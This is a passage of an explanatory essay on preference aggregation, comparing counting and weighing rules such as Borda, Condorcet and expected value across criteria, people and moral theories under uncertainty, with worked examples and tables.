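When the contexts are criteria, there may be no way to say how much of a gain on one makes up for a loss on another. In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between pairs of imaginary marriage partners. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The first beats the second on intelligence and wealth, the second beats the third on intelligence and looks, and the third beats the first on looks and wealth. Seventeen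 students' choices followed this cycle.

Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit argued in 1988 that cyclic choices need not be unreasonable, because even a reflective person may have practical reasons to compare options by a rule that sometimes produces cycles. They concluded that transitivity is a powerful requirement but not always an overriding one. In *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, Butler and Blavatskyy (2019) also defend cyclic choices, pointing out that Condorcet's paradox can arise within one person who compares risky options attribute by attribute.

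Counting criteria saves a person from deciding how much intelligence is worth how much money. But it doesn't identify a best option when all three partners are available, because each loses to another. The result also depends on how we divide the criteria. Suppose three chatbot answers rank, from best to worst, a, b, c on accuracy, b, c, a on brevity, and c, a, b on tone. If we split tone into warmth and politeness, which both rank the answers the same way as tone, and count all four criteria equally, c beats a with probability 0.75 and ties with b. Now c is the only answer that doesn't lose to another, although the answers haven't changed. To prevent this, someone has to decide how much each criterion matters, which is part of the judgement that counting was supposed to avoid.

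### Counting people or weighing their interests

When each context is a person, choosing the option that wins most often means counting how many people prefer each option. The alternative is to weigh how much each person gains or loses. *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* shows that the two methods can differ greatly even when majority preferences form no cycle. If rankings are single-peaked, the median option beats all the others, but almost everyone might consider it only slightly better than the worst option.

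For example, suppose 50 people give the options left, middle and right utilities of 1, 0.01 and 0. Another 50 give them 0, 0.01 and 1, and one person gives them 0, 1 and 0. The middle option beats each of the others by 51 votes to 50, but its average utility is only about 0.02. A coin toss between left and right would give everyone except that one person an expected utility of 0.5.

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for weighing. He imagined an impartial observer who has to choose for a group without knowing which member they will turn out to be. The observer has an equal chance of being each person, and when they imagine being someone, they adopt that person's preferences. The choice is then a gamble over identities, and an observer who follows expected utility theory chooses the option with the highest average utility. In the college example, they would mention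 the Pell Grant.

The observer's identity is drawn at random, and this is the same draw that defines p(a,b). An observer who chose the option more likely to win would leave out the grant, because leaving it out makes them better off with probability 0.8. Harsanyi's argument thus treats people as states of the world, and a rule that ignores the stakes looks as bad here as it did with dollars.

The standard reply is that utilities may not be comparable between people. If we multiply all of one person's utilities by ten, none of their preferences change, even among gambles, but their influence on the average grows tenfold. If the low-income students' 20 were only 2 in the other students' units, the observer would leave out the grant. Harsanyi thought that we can compare utilities by imagining ourselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes. But two impartial observers might imagine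 this differently, and people's choices wouldn't show which of them was right. Counting how many people prefer each option needs no common unit, since everyone gets one vote on each pair.

### False reports

Unlike states and criteria, people can lie about their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda's rule can reward this. The table shows how the Borda sums in the 60–30–10 example change when whole groups misreport their rankings.

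| Reports | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | b |
| The 60% report a, c, b | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | a |
| The 30% also misreport, as c, b, a | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | c |

The 60% get their favourite by pretending that b is the worst. An annotator who sees only pairs can do this by choosing c over b whenever the two appear together. But the 30%, who like a least, can respond by pretending to like c best. Then c wins, and the 60% are worse off than if everyone had been honest, because c is the option they actually like least.

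If everyone reported honestly, a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner would choose *a*. The 60% would have no reason to lie, and nobody else could stop *a* from winning. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if three or more options can win, then under every voting rule without a dictator or an element of chance, a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Lying is even more powerful when a rule weighs interests, because someone who reports utilities can claim 1,000 instead of 10, while a false ranking can at most move an option from first to last.

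### Moral theories

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true can treat each theory as a context and their credence in it, meaning how strongly they believe it, as that context's probability. In 2016, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that such a person choose by a weighted Borda rule, which ranks options by their Borda scores under these probabilities. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) defends the idea at length.

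In one of the book's examples, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that an acquittal will set off a deadly riot. She could also order a retrial, which would make a riot much less likely.

| Credence | Theory | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Utilitarian | convict, retry, acquit |
| 34% | Common-sense | retry, acquit, convict |
| 31% | Deontological | acquit, retry, convict |

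If she follows the theory she finds most probable, she convicts an innocent person, even though she has 65% credence in theories that rank that option last. The Borda rule recommends the retrial, which every theory ranks first or second.

The retrial is also the Condorcet winner, so this case doesn't favour Borda over Condorcet, but another example in the book does. A military commander has four options and some credence in five theories. The Simpson–Kramer method, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, selects option D. She then hears new arguments for a theory that ranks D above B, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 1/4. The method now selects B. It seems perverse that believing a theory more should lead to an option that the theory ranks lower. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options, every rule that always picks the Condorcet winner can fail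 in this way, whereas Borda's rule can't. The danger of false reports doesn't count against Borda's rule here, because the decision-maker already knows how each theory ranks the options.

Ranks are used because moral theories may not share a scale. *Moral Uncertainty* suggests that Kant's ethics ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but gives no measure of how much worse. Even when theories do measure these differences, there may be no way to compare them across theories. For example, utilitarianism favours killing one person to save fifty and a rights-based theory forbids it, but it is unclear under which theory more is at stake.

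When theories do share a scale, the book rejects the Borda rule in favour of choosing the option with the highest expected value. Suppose option A is permissible and option B slightly wrong according to a theory with 51% credence, while A is gravely wrong and B permissible according to a theory with 49% credence. With only these two options, the Borda rule picks A by 51 to 49, which seems reckless given the 49% credence that A is gravely wrong.

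Another argument is that people may not know what kind of uncertainty they have. Someone may wonder whether chickens are persons in the morally relevant sense without knowing whether the doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if the right choice depended on which of these the doubt was about. If this is correct, what matters is whether the gaps in one context are comparable with those in another, and not, in itself, whether contexts are states or theories.

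### How many options are there?

The result of Borda's rule depends on which options are included, and in moral decisions it is often unclear what counts as one option. *Moral Uncertainty* describes a manager with three job applicants. A is a single mother with no other job prospects, B is the best qualified, and C is a young man from a poor background. The manager has 30% credence in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B.

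Now suppose B could start on either Monday or Tuesday, and that all three theories are indifferent between the two. If these count as separate options, the average number of options below each one changes as follows, with ties counted as one half:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B as one option | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| B as two options | 1.7 | 1.4 each | 1.5 |

A gets the job instead of C because of a detail about B that nobody cares about. Reward models have the same problem with paraphrases.

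MacAskill responds by giving each option a weight and adding up the weights of the options ranked above and below it, instead of counting them. The two versions of B then share the weight of one applicant, which restores the original scores, and C gets the job. This works as long as the theories are indifferent between the versions. If all three theories slightly prefer the Monday start, hiring B on Monday comes first even with the weights, although B was originally last.

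Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, doubts that there is any natural way to choose the weights. He also objects that Borda's rule treats the steps between places in a ranking as equal, which brings back a scale that purely ordinal theories don't have. His alternative rules out an option only if another beats it by majority and does at least as well against every other option. B's starting day doesn't change the result under this rule, but the rule permits the manager to hire any of the three applicants.

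### Extreme values and repeated choices

If the contexts in the opening example are moral theories, choosing option a looks more reasonable. Suppose a is better by 1 unit under theories with 99% of the credence, and worse by 1,000 under a theory with the other 1%. If the 1,000 only reflects the units chosen to state that theory, averaging the values makes the choice depend on the least plausible theory. Averaging ranks prevents this, because a theory with 1% credence can change an option's average percentile by at most 0.01. But if the theories do use the same units, ignoring the 1,000 is as serious a mistake as it was with dollars.

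Variance normalisation is a compromise for theories in which the gaps between values are meaningful but there is no common unit. It rescales each theory so that its values have the same spread across the options, and then averages them. In the 60–30–10 example, the scores are 0.32 for a, −0.02 for b and −0.30 for c. It picks a, unlike Borda's rule, because it reflects the large gap between a and b in the 60% row and the small gap between b and c. Raising a's utility in that row from 10 to 1,000 increases its score by less than 0.01, so extreme values have little influence. But the result still depends on which options are on the menu, because the spread is calculated across them.

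Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* raises a problem for both methods. Rules that avoid comparing values between theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory. In a simple case, a person has equal credence in three theories and can accept or refuse each of three proposals. The table gives the value of accepting each proposal under each theory.

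| Proposal | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Second | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| Third | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Two of the three theories favour each proposal, so Borda's rule accepts them all. Variance normalisation does too, because it weights every theory equally when there are only two options. Yet refusing every proposal would have been better according to all three theories. The lack of a common scale doesn't justify this result, because showing that it is worse only requires comparing values within each theory. Similarly, three voters can pass three policies by two votes to one, even though each voter would have preferred to pass none.

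The person could avoid this by ranking complete plans at the start, since every theory ranks refusing all three proposals above accepting all three. They would then have to stick to the plan even when most of the theories favoured a proposal, like the resolute person in the money pump.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) propose imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and doing what that parliament would decide. In the version they prefer, a proposal's chance of passing equals its share of the votes. If the delegates could make deals across several votes, they would have good reason to agree to reject all three proposals.
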